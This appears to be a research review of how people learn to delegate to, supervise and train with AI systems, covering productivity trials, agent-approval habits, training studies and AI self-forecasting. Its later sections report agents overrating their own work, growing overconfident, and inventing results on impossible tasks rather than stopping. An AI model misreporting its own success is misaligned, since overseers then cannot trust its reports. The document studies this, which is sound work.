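Feedback is the most likely reason that people learned in one study and not in the other. After each judgement about the dots, participants learned exactly what they had been trying to predict. In the experiments on simple tasks, nobody saw the timer and each person did each task only one way, so someone who used the AI didn't find out how long she had taken or how long she would have needed without it. She became more familiar with the AI without testing her belief about its speed.

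The studies also differ in length, and fifty judgements give people far more opportunity to learn than two tasks. A proper test would repeat the experiment on simple tasks and show half the participants their own times, along with the average time of people who worked the other way. Such feedback might not be enough for harder skills, since feedback after every answer did not improve delegation in the picture-labelling experiments. But people should find it easier to learn how long prompting takes, because it comes up in every task.

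### How fast do developers think they are?

Professionals can make the same mistake about tasks that last hours. A well-known example comes from a trial that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran between February and June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

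For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers predicted that they would need 76 minutes with it. After the study they believed they had needed 80, but they had actually needed 119. Although the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a margin of error from 102 to 139 minutes, the developers were clearly wrong to believe that AI had saved them a lot of time. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting 61 and 62 minutes.

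The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They also reported their own time for every task, which gave them information that the people doing simple tasks lacked. But no developer did the same task both with and without AI, and each completed only about fifteen tasks of very different lengths. Few people would notice a 19% difference in such a list without calculating it.

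Becker and colleagues also checked whether the developers improved with practice. The slowdown changed little when they excluded each developer's first eight tasks with AI, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to suggest that the skill takes a long time to learn. After publication, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours before the study began. Counting both, the advantage falls to roughly zero, but two people are too few to settle the question.

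A later experiment did not find the slowdown again. METR (2026) started it in August 2025 with better tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. When they could use AI, those ten took an estimated 18% less time (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both margins of error include no effect.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Developers who ran several agents at once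 also found it hard to say how long any task had taken.

The original developers went from being slower with AI to probably being faster, but this doesn't show that they learned to use it better. By then they had better models and had changed which tasks they submitted, and only ten of the original sixteen took part. To find out how much of the change was due to skill, METR would have to give the same models to people with different amounts of experience and have them do the same tasks.

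Developers may have some sense of which tasks AI helps with. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimates that AI reduced the time spent on tasks by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. People can be too optimistic about AI on average and still choose better than chance which tasks to give it.

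Surveys are a poor way to measure such progress. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast and produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. People with more experience of AI tools reported greater gains, but this could reflect greater enthusiasm rather than greater skill. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the trial and corrected for the tendency to overestimate, though it recognises that they may have overcorrected or may do work that AI helps with less.

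### Do long-standing users succeed more often?

AI companies can observe far more people than researchers can enrol in a trial. Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations from one week in February 2026 on its chat service, Claude.ai. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. Anthropic used Claude to judge which conversations had succeeded.

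Long-standing users also used Claude more for their jobs and less for personal matters. Their typical requests included managing code and revising manuscripts, while newer users more often asked for haikus or sports scores. The gap shrank to about three points when Anthropic compared people within the same narrowly defined task, and was about four points when it also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the user's country.

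The most encouraging explanation is that people learn to use Claude by using it. If so, even the adjusted figures may understate how much they learn. Knowing which tasks to give an AI is a large part of delegating well, and comparing users within the same task doesn't measure that skill. Some "new" users will also have practiced for years with other chatbots, which narrows the gap between the groups.

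But the gap could exist even if nobody improved. People who signed up early may have been better at using AI from their first day, for example because more of them were programmers. Comparing people on the same task doesn't remove this difference, since a programmer and a beginner can ask for the same kind of help in different ways.

Successful users are also more likely to stay. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, and these rates never change. After six months, 10% of the stronger users and 70% of the weaker ones have left, so 45 strong users and 15 weak ones remain of every hundred who joined. If they all use Claude equally often, they succeed 65% of the time, compared with 60% for newcomers. These numbers are invented and the departures are steep, but smaller losses combined with a difference between early and late adopters would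 have the same effect. Anthropic acknowledges that selective departures and differences between early and late adopters are both possible.

More controls of the same kind can't solve this problem, because

time since sign-up = today's date − date of sign-up.

In data from a single week, people with more experience of Claude also joined earlier, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from differences between early and late joiners. A company can get around this by following the same people for months, including those who leave. But the models also improve over those months, so people's success rates may rise even if they learn nothing. The cleanest test would be to give a random half of a waiting list access to a new Anthropic product six months before the rest, then have everyone do the same tasks with the same model, including people who had lost interest.

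Nobody seems to have run such a lottery, but Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot connected to web search, between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, to make it likely that the data included each person's first conversation.

Over those six months, messages across all users became about one and a half times as complex, measured by sentence length, and users asked for more research and writing and fewer simple facts. Most of this change came from new users who used the chatbot differently from the start. Individual users changed little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, and the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by no more than 2%. People who went on to become heavy users already completed more tasks and wrote more complex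 messages in their early conversations.

Individuals did change in one way, bringing roughly 10–30% fewer different purposes and subjects to the chatbot. That makes sense if they had learned what it did well, but it also made them less likely to notice when it became good at something else.

These findings make it likely that selection explains a good part of Anthropic's gap, but they don't show that it explains all of it. A person who mostly looks up facts has less to learn than one who directs an agent, and averages can hide some users who improved and others who got worse. The measure of completed tasks is also weak. Two people who labelled a sample of conversations agreed on only 62% of them, and the AI that labelled the rest often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had no definite task. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete the request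 was, which leaves their evidence for stable success weaker than their evidence for stable habits.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experience could also change how people supervise an agent, whether or not it changes their success rate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

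Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or correct Claude. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Those reasons fit Anthropic's interpretation, but the percentages combine new and experienced users.

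If Anthropic is right, experienced users have shifted their attention from routine steps to the ones that matter. But the figures would look much the same if these users had grown tired of approving actions. Someone who has to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing. Once she turns approvals off, she can stop it only by interrupting, so her interruptions could rise even if she objects no more often than before. Longer turns could also explain the increase. Interruptions per turn rose by a factor of 1.8, so if experienced users' turns are 1.8 times as long, they interrupt no more often per minute of work.

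The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The study included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared five months later, so reaching 750 sessions meant starting about five a day. They may have preferred to work without approvals from the beginning, and some may have just needed time to find the setting. Anthropic also reports that its own staff intervened less over time, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have become better at directing Claude, but Claude was also improving over those months.

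Turning off approvals gives up little oversight if people weren't checking the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission requests, and reviewing them "can become habitual". But the approval rate alone doesn't show how well people check, because a user who refuses 3% of requests could be refusing exactly the harmful ones or choosing at random. To tell the difference, researchers would have to know which requests deserved refusal, for example by planting a few harmful ones in a test project.

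For interruptions, too, the important question is whether the same people get better with experience at stopping the agent before a mistake does damage. The quiz teams, for instance, usually muted their unreliable AI teammates too late. An experienced developer who interrupts in 9% of turns may be catching errors early, or may be noticing them only after the agent has spent half an hour building on them. Now that several Claude Code plans let the agent continue without step-by-step approval by default, the timing of interruptions will be better evidence of skill than the number of approvals.

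## Can the skill be taught, and does it carry over?

If practice alone teaches people little about directing AI, training might do better. But a course is worth the time only if people still use what they learned after it ends. Psychologists call this transfer, which means using a skill outside the setting where it was learned.

Suppose the analyst's company sends her on a course where a trainer helps her direct an agent through a market report. What she learns could carry over to other market reports, other kinds of work, other models or the people she manages. Evidence that it carries over to one of these is weak evidence that it carries over to the rest.

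| Transfer to | What the analyst would do better | A convincing test |
|---|---|---|
| A later task without support | Direct the agent through her next market report without the trainer | Weeks later, trained and untrained people direct the same AI on a new report with no help |
| A different kind of task | Use the agent to plan an office move or clean up a database | Both groups do work unlike anything in the course, including tasks they should keep for themselves |
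| A new model | Direct the agent's successor | Both groups switch to a model with different strengths, and researchers record how long they take to adjust |
| Directing people, or from people to AI | Brief a new colleague | A random half of a group trains with AI agents, then everyone leads human teams. Another experiment does the reverse |

All of these tests need a randomly chosen comparison group, because people without training also improve with practice. They should also mix tasks that suit the AI with tasks that don't. Otherwise, a course that just makes people delegate more, or less, could appear to have improved their judgement.

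Good work during a course is weak evidence that the skill will carry over. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) argue that people's results with an AI do not determine what they carry forward to the next task. They discuss medical trainees who received advice from a biased AI and later repeated its bias when working alone, although the trainees also did slightly better on cases where the AI had been right. Studies like that one test what people can do without the AI. To test whether someone has learned to direct an AI, researchers have to observe them using one without the trainer's help.

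### Stating goals and splitting up tasks

Kewenig and colleagues did this with a scaffold, a temporary support for doing a task. Each of their 297 participants, recruited online in the United States, wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3. One brief advised a city on a four-day week for its staff, and the other advised a consulting firm's client on hybrid work. Half the participants wrote the city brief first.

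For the first brief, 153 participants had the scaffold. After they typed a request, it prompted them to specify the message, the reader, what the reader should take away, and the brief's main purpose and scope. It then suggested analyses, a structure and points to address, based on what they had written so far. The other 144 participants had an ordinary chat window beside their document. Neither group had the scaffold for the second brief.

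An AI judge scored all 594 briefs on seven criteria after the researchers had removed the formatting. Briefs written with the scaffold scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those written without it. On the second brief, the people who had used the scaffold still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, though that difference is only just distinguishable from zero. Both effects are small. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a brief from the scaffold group would score higher than one from the other group about 58% of the time in the first task and 56% in the second, compared with 50% by chance.

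Human raters also scored 107 of the briefs. The difference between the groups was larger in their scores, at about 0.44 points in the first task and 0.43 in the second, compared with 0.07 in each task in the AI judge's scores. The raters saw the original formatting, and the scaffold group's briefs had more headings, so layout may have raised that group's scores. But the raters' scores differed most on how feasible the recommendations were, which headings alone are unlikely to explain.

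The scaffold also seems to have changed how people wrote prompts. In the second task, people who had used it scored 14.4 out of 39 for stating goals and dividing up the work, compared with 11.1 for the others. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations overall, 0.30 for goals and 0.26 for dividing up the work. Kewenig and colleagues scored only prompts written after they had removed the scaffold, so there is no comparison for the first task.

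Forty percent of participants pasted in the wording of the assignment and received a prompting score of zero, even though the best briefs earned a bonus. Copying was slightly less common among former scaffold users (37%) than among the others (44%). Without the people who copied, the average scores work out to 22.8 for former scaffold users and 19.7 for the others, so the improvement did not come only from fewer people copying.

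| | Scaffold group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental load, first brief (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Mental load, second brief (1 to 10) | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Recalled topic of first brief | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled topic of second brief | 54% | 38% |

People who used the scaffold worked harder and liked it less. They rated the AI's helpfulness about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale, and their own control a quarter of a point lower. Their extra effort ended when the scaffold was removed, so they seem to have kept their later advantage without working harder. If the advantage lasts, people can spend eleven and a half minutes once and keep the habit, but if it fades by the next day, they have to spend that time again on every brief.

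The recall figures come from a survey about three days later, which only 159 people completed. It asked what each brief had been about, and the researchers accepted the two topics in either order. The difference is evidence that people had engaged a little more with the work, but not that they had kept any skill at directing AI. The size of the difference is also very uncertain, since the scaffold could have multiplied the odds of remembering the first brief's topic by anything from 1.2 to 21.

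The experiment gives some evidence that the skill carries over to a later task done without support, but the second brief followed in the same session and closely resembled the first. Someone who has just worked out how to phase in a four-day week might reuse the same points for hybrid work, and write a better brief without having learned anything about prompting. Kewenig and colleagues also did not preregister the study, which would have meant publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Without preregistration, researchers have more freedom to choose, even unintentionally, the analyses that favour their idea. Every participant also had the same AI and the same assignment, so the study tested how people instruct an AI, but not how they decide which tasks to give it.

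### Changing a habit without better self-knowledge

Training can change how people control their work without improving how they monitor it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise ten fraction arithmetic problems and then take a six-question test without AI. One group had no AI during practice either. The other four practised with an assistant that gave hints, and gave the full answer if explicitly asked.

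In two of these four groups, people read a short note after each problem about how they had used the assistant. The note described what they had asked for, what that meant for their practice, and something to pay attention to on the next problem. Maier and colleagues call this metacognitive feedback. In two groups, one of which also received the notes, people earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for.

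| Group | Asked for the full answer | Correct on the test | Test score minus own forecast | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| AI only | 18% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AI and reduced points | 15% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AI, feedback and reduced points | 10% | 64% | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the answer to a given problem and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half. Each change was about five percentage points. The margins of error extend to no effect, so the evidence is modest. Reducing the points had no clear effect on either outcome. Feedback seems mainly to have interrupted a habit. After asking for one answer, people asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it.

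Before the test, participants predicted how many questions they would get right. On average, every group underestimated its score by half a question to one question. Participants also rated their confidence in each test answer, and the last column gives the average chance that someone was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. Neither measure differed detectably between the groups.

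The feedback gave people no new reason to revise these judgements, because Maier and colleagues had instructed the AI that wrote it never to mention whether an answer was right. Participants in every group saw the correct answers, but the feedback covered only their requests for help.

People can also change what they do by moving their threshold for asking for help. Suppose someone asks for the answer whenever she thinks she has less than a 60% chance of solving the problem. After reading that the assistant did most of the work on the last one, she lowers her threshold to 30%. She now asks less often, but the accuracy of her estimates hasn't changed. In the picture-labelling experiment, the advice to delegate more similarly raised people's threshold without improving their self-knowledge.

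The experiment could easily have missed a small gain in self-knowledge. The discrimination measure excluded 303 people who got every test question right or every one wrong, and each of the others gave only six answers. People with feedback scored 0.05 higher than people with AI alone, with a margin of error of about 0.09. The forecasts are also a rough measure, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate in the average.

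Asking for less help is not in itself an improvement for a manager of AI agents. The participants were practising fractions, so each answer they requested meant less practice. The analyst wants a finished report, and a habit of asking for less help could waste her afternoon.

### Learning caution from an AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) shows that people can become better calibrated in a single session. In this preregistered experiment, 300 novices looked at photographs of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer when found in abnormal numbers. They saw the correct answer after each of the first hundred cells and an AI's prediction after each of the next hundred. They then took a final test without seeing correct answers or AI predictions.

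Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time. Each person saw them in one of three forms. The first was the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy because it had learned from people's probability judgements. The second was corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than 80% of the cells. The third was only a label, "blast" or "non-blast".

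Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. To describe the change, the study uses a formula much like Li and Steyvers' for trust in an AI:

log(q/(1 − q)) = β + α × log(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the probability a person states, and q is how often cells given that probability are blasts. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0 is perfectly calibrated, and an α below 1 means that their probabilities are too extreme. In the cautious group, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55, while in the other two it stayed near 0.3. Ignoring β, which was small, a stated 90% in the cautious group meant a true chance of about 65% at first and about 77% by the end, so its members were still overconfident, but much less than before.

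People in the cautious group seem to have lowered their certainty about all the cells, without clearly learning which ones deserved more doubt. Their discrimination improved no more reliably than that of the other groups, and accuracy rose by three or four points whatever form of prediction people saw. A general drop in certainty would help someone decide how many tasks to keep but not which ones, so it corrects only half of the problem that Fügener and colleagues found.

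Still, watching a cautious AI is simpler than earlier calibration training. According to the study, that training usually combined expert teaching with personal feedback, and telling people only whether they were right has not worked. An employer could include watching a cautious AI in a course. This might help people get more from AI, since better-calibrated people gained more from it in the experiment by Caplin and colleagues, but nobody tested whether the study's participants used AI any better afterwards.

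Caution is the right lesson only for overconfident people. The people practising fractions underestimated their scores, and a cautious example might have made their estimates less accurate. An AI that understates its confidence could also do harm at work, because users might override its good answers. The study argues against secretly misreporting a model's confidence, and recommends keeping the model's true probabilities available alongside any version designed for teaching. It covered only one visual task in one session, so it cannot show that the caution lasts or carries over to other tasks.

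### Courses and briefings

Schools and employers are more likely to offer a course in AI literacy, which usually means understanding, using and evaluating AI. Researchers often measure literacy with a questionnaire, which can miss what people do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, and a control group scored 51.4. They gained most on data literacy, but their scores for recognising persuasion by AI did not detectably differ from the control group's. A questionnaire can also miss learning. Former users of the writing scaffold wrote prompts with clearer goals but did not report setting them.

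*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that AI literacy changes how students rely on AI, for example by making them check its output, but doesn't make them use it less. That is plausible, but a correlation between literacy and checking cannot show whether a course would make students check more, because careful students may both check more and learn more about AI.

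Trials that look at behaviour have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 trial titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Both results could be right, because managing one's use of an AI during a task and rejecting its wrong advice are different skills.

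*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports partial success in teaching people about AI and prompting to counter sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In the study's ranking task, people's mistakes spread into the AI's replies, which made its advice and then their final answers worse. After the training, the AI copied people's wrong rankings less directly and gave better advice, but mistakes still spread. An analyst who wrongly says in her prompt that notice periods in Poland are always one month may get a fluent summary built around that error. Knowing about sycophancy won't help her much if she doesn't know she has made a mistake.

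It may be more useful to tell people about the particular system they will work with. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people work with an AI on a simulated surveillance mission. Some read a description of the AI beforehand, some trained alongside it, and the rest had no preparation. Both kinds of preparation helped people find good ways of sharing the work sooner, and those who read the description did so soonest. The most valuable information was how the AI made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a person. But people who had only read about the AI were too cautious to score highly. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration, but did not test the combination.

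A warning on the screen takes even less effort to provide. In *Mind Over Machine*, a pilot study by Schneider and Kharlamova (2025), people took longer to respond and regulated their own work more when ChatGPT's disclaimer about errors was easier to see. Slower responses are a sign of thought but not necessarily of better decisions, and people may stop noticing the disclaimer after a week.

Few of these studies record which tasks people hand over. Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023) address delegation directly in *AI Knowledge* and treat knowledge about AI as a way to improve it. In the jagged-frontier experiment, a short introduction to prompting failed to help consultants, which suggests that such knowledge has to include where the system fails. A limited search found no trial of workplace training that measured employees' delegation choices, though one may exist.

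A company could easily run such a trial by choosing at random which teams take a course this spring and which take it in the autumn. During the summer, it would mix into every team's normal work some tasks that it had already tested many times on the agent. If the course works, the trained teams should hand the agent more of the tasks it does well and fewer of those it does badly, and spend less time in total for the same quality.

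### When the model changes

Even a good course on one model can go out of date, and a better model can make a team's results worse for a while. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) showed this in experiments with an abstract game. Suppose, for example, that an agent gets 80 wage tables right and 20 legal summaries wrong. The analyst knows this, so she accepts the tables unchecked and writes the summaries herself, getting 19 right. Together they produce 99 correct documents out of 100.

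The developer then releases a version that is right 90% of the time. It now gets 18 of the summaries right, but makes mistakes in eight of the tables. If the analyst carries on as before, the total falls to 91. She is still doing legal work that the agent could do almost as well, and she isn't looking for the new errors in the tables.

People do adjust to updates, but they can be slow. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes evidence that results drop after an update and gradually return to their earlier level as users revise their mental models. It argues that recovery takes longer when users can't tell how the system's reasoning has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, so the analyst may not feel that anything is wrong.

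A better model can also go partly to waste if people keep instructing it as they did the old one. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much. They gave 1,893 people at least ten tries each to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. Chance decided whether a person used DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3, and nobody knew which one they had. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the picture. The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, which let them split the improvement in two:

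effect of the model = new model with old prompts − old model with old prompts

effect of prompting = new model with new prompts − new model with old prompts

The model accounted for 51% of the improvement and the changed prompts for 49%. People at all levels of skill found better prompts by trial and error. When GPT-4 rewrote their prompts, 58% of the gain disappeared, so having an AI adjust the prompts did not work here, at least with the systems of December 2023.

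This result shows that adapting helps and that people starting fresh with a better model can adapt within an hour. But nobody in the experiment had to change models. Someone with a year of habits from DALL-E 2 might have kept writing the old kind of prompt. Participants could also see the target picture and how close they came after each attempt, which is much better feedback than an analyst gets on a legal summary.

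In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied records of about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 2023 and 2024. They separated what people asked for from the phrases they used to ask for it, such as "can you help me". Most users settled into a few such phrases within three to five sessions and then kept them. But when 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as a typical beginner's.

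Zhu and colleagues measured how far people's first prompts to GPT-4 differed from their last ones to GPT-3.5, and they interpret the difference as renewed exploration. That would be encouraging, because it suggests that a new model can lead people to change old habits. However, someone who changed phrasing once and then stuck to it would also show a large difference. These users had also chosen to try GPT-4 and may have wanted it for different work, which the study did not measure. It also did not measure whether their new prompts were better.

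Some users lose something when they switch to a new model, even if it is better on average. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which studied the campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, found that part of a model's value comes from users' familiarity with it and the ways of working they have established. That value does not carry over to the replacement immediately, and an update that helps one person can disrupt another's work.

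None of these studies tracks which tasks experienced delegators hand over before and after a change of model. Until one does, it seems sensible for a course to spend less time on what a current model does well and more on how to find out what any model does well. The analyst could keep twenty old tasks with known answers and give them to every new version. Twenty tasks would be too few to detect small differences, but enough to notice that the agent had started making mistakes in a tenth or more of her tables.

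### Other kinds of task, and other people

These experiments provide no evidence of transfer to a different kind of task. Both briefs were about working arrangements, and the fraction test used new numbers with the same operations. Biswas and colleagues found that people carry beliefs about an AI from one task to the next, but people can carry over incorrect beliefs as well as correct ones. Some skills probably do transfer, such as saying what counts as done or asking to see an email before the agent sends it, because they don't depend on what the agent is good at. Knowing when to trust the agent's wage tables does depend on that, so it is unlikely to help someone judge the agent's travel plans.

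The same search found no experiment that trained people to direct AI and then tested them as managers of people, or the reverse. The correlation of 0.81 between how well people lead human teams and how well they lead AI teams doesn't show whether practice at one improves the other.

An experiment of this kind should look for harm as well as benefit. Someone who has learned to spell out every limit for an agent may give a new colleague clearer instructions, but may irritate an experienced one by stating limits he already knows. A manager of people who starts managing agents may explain the purpose of the work well but accept confident answers too readily. Researchers who measured only the clarity of instructions would see improvement in both cases and miss the harm.

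## Could AI systems decide who does what?

The analyst may not need to judge the agent's abilities for much longer. If an AI system could predict its own failures, it could do the parts of her report that suit it, pass others to a better model, ask her what she meant and hand back the rest. She wouldn't have to relearn its strengths after every update. The picture-labelling experiments suggest this could help a lot, because the AI was much better than people at choosing which pictures to pass to the other.

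That AI had a usable estimate of p, its chance of being right about each picture. A system that divides up office work needs a similar estimate for tasks that take hours. Most of the research so far is about this estimate, but the system also needs information about the people, because the rule p > C/H depends on how long the analyst would take to check the work (C) and to do it herself (H).

### Forecasting its own success

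In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked GPT, Claude and Llama models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. All were overconfident, but most were better than chance at picking out the tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model earned a dollar if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost a dollar if it accepted and failed. Each model could do about half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as results came in, and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience,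 mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. All the models chose fairly sensibly given their own forecasts of success, but those forecasts stayed too high.

Ten models also repaired real software and gave a new forecast after each step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, even on tasks they went on to fail, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before acting, such as o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better. An agent that grows more overconfident as it works becomes less likely to ask for help the longer it has been going wrong.

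Tests published in 2026 have mostly found the same overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs, then asked another copy of each model how likely the finished repair was to be correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, before it attempted 87 open conjectures in geometry, how likely it was to settle them.

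| Model | Work | Average forecast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Software repairs | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 61% | 27% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The model may be better calibrated in general than its results on these conjectures suggest. It chose them itself from problems it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and anyone who picks tasks this way will tend to pick ones they have overestimated. Its ranking was still useful, since it settled four of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance and five of the other 70.

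AI models can overrate or underrate their own work. In preliminary tests for Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's *AgentTime* (2026), agents rebuilt existing programs and then scored the results. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that earned less than 50, while Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself more than ten points too low. A person who used these self-assigned scores to choose between the two models could easily choose the wrong one.

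Small models are attractive because they are cheap, but they may be the worst at predicting their own performance. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models' forecasts with their results on two sets of computer tasks. GLM-5.2 was too optimistic by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

### What correction can fix

Anyone with a record of a model's past forecasts and results can correct its average overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical adjustment reduced the typical gap between GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts and its success rate to about one percentage point. But the model was more confident in a good repair than in a bad one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The adjustment does not change how the model ranks repairs by confidence.

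Suppose a repair takes a developer three hours by hand, while instructing the agent and checking its work takes an hour and a half. If she redoes failed repairs by hand, delegating saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. If the agent forecasts a 73% chance of success for every repair but succeeds at 35%, she would delegate them all and spend an average of 1.5 + 0.65 × 3 = 3.45 hours on each. Calibrating the forecast to 35% would lead her to do every repair herself, saving 27 minutes each. Saving more would require discrimination, the ability to tell which repairs the agent will get right. With perfect discrimination, she would delegate only those repairs, and the average would fall by another half hour, to 0.35 × 1.5 + 0.65 × 3 = 2.48 hours.

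Training may improve both. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating, at every step, a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. In a simulated household, its typical calibration gap fell from 42 points to less than 12, and it completed no fewer tasks. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, which a system needs to know to route them. It was worse at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. The study shows that such forecasts can be trained, but the model and tasks were simple, so today's leading agents may not improve as much.

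### Handing work back

An agent can recognise that a task is impossible and carry on anyway. In Nelson and Narens's terms, its monitoring can be better than its control. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on GPT-5.5 on 64 tasks that it could not properly complete. In one, a user asked for eleven lost records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84% of the tasks, but it also stopped, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 41%.

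The researchers then searched automatically for better instructions and control software around the model. On the tasks used for the search, the share the model handled properly rose from 45% to 94%. A similar search to improve a shop's customer-service agent went less well. On new tasks, the agent handed back impossible requests no more often than before, and it completed only 28% of possible requests, down from 59%. When the search also rewarded completing possible tasks, the agent still completed 59% of them and handled 31% of the impossible ones properly, up from 25%, a difference of two tasks out of 32. An agent that hands back too many tasks can be as useless as one that never hands any back, so both errors have to count.

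### Models as managers

A system that assigns work also has to explain it and use the results. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 direct the cheaper GPT-5-mini on 200 software repairs. Sonnet could read only the problem and GPT-5-mini's reports, and GPT-5-mini did everything that involved the code.

| Arrangement | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 directs GPT-5-mini | 62% |
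| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.6 only reviews GPT-5-mini's work | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 51% |

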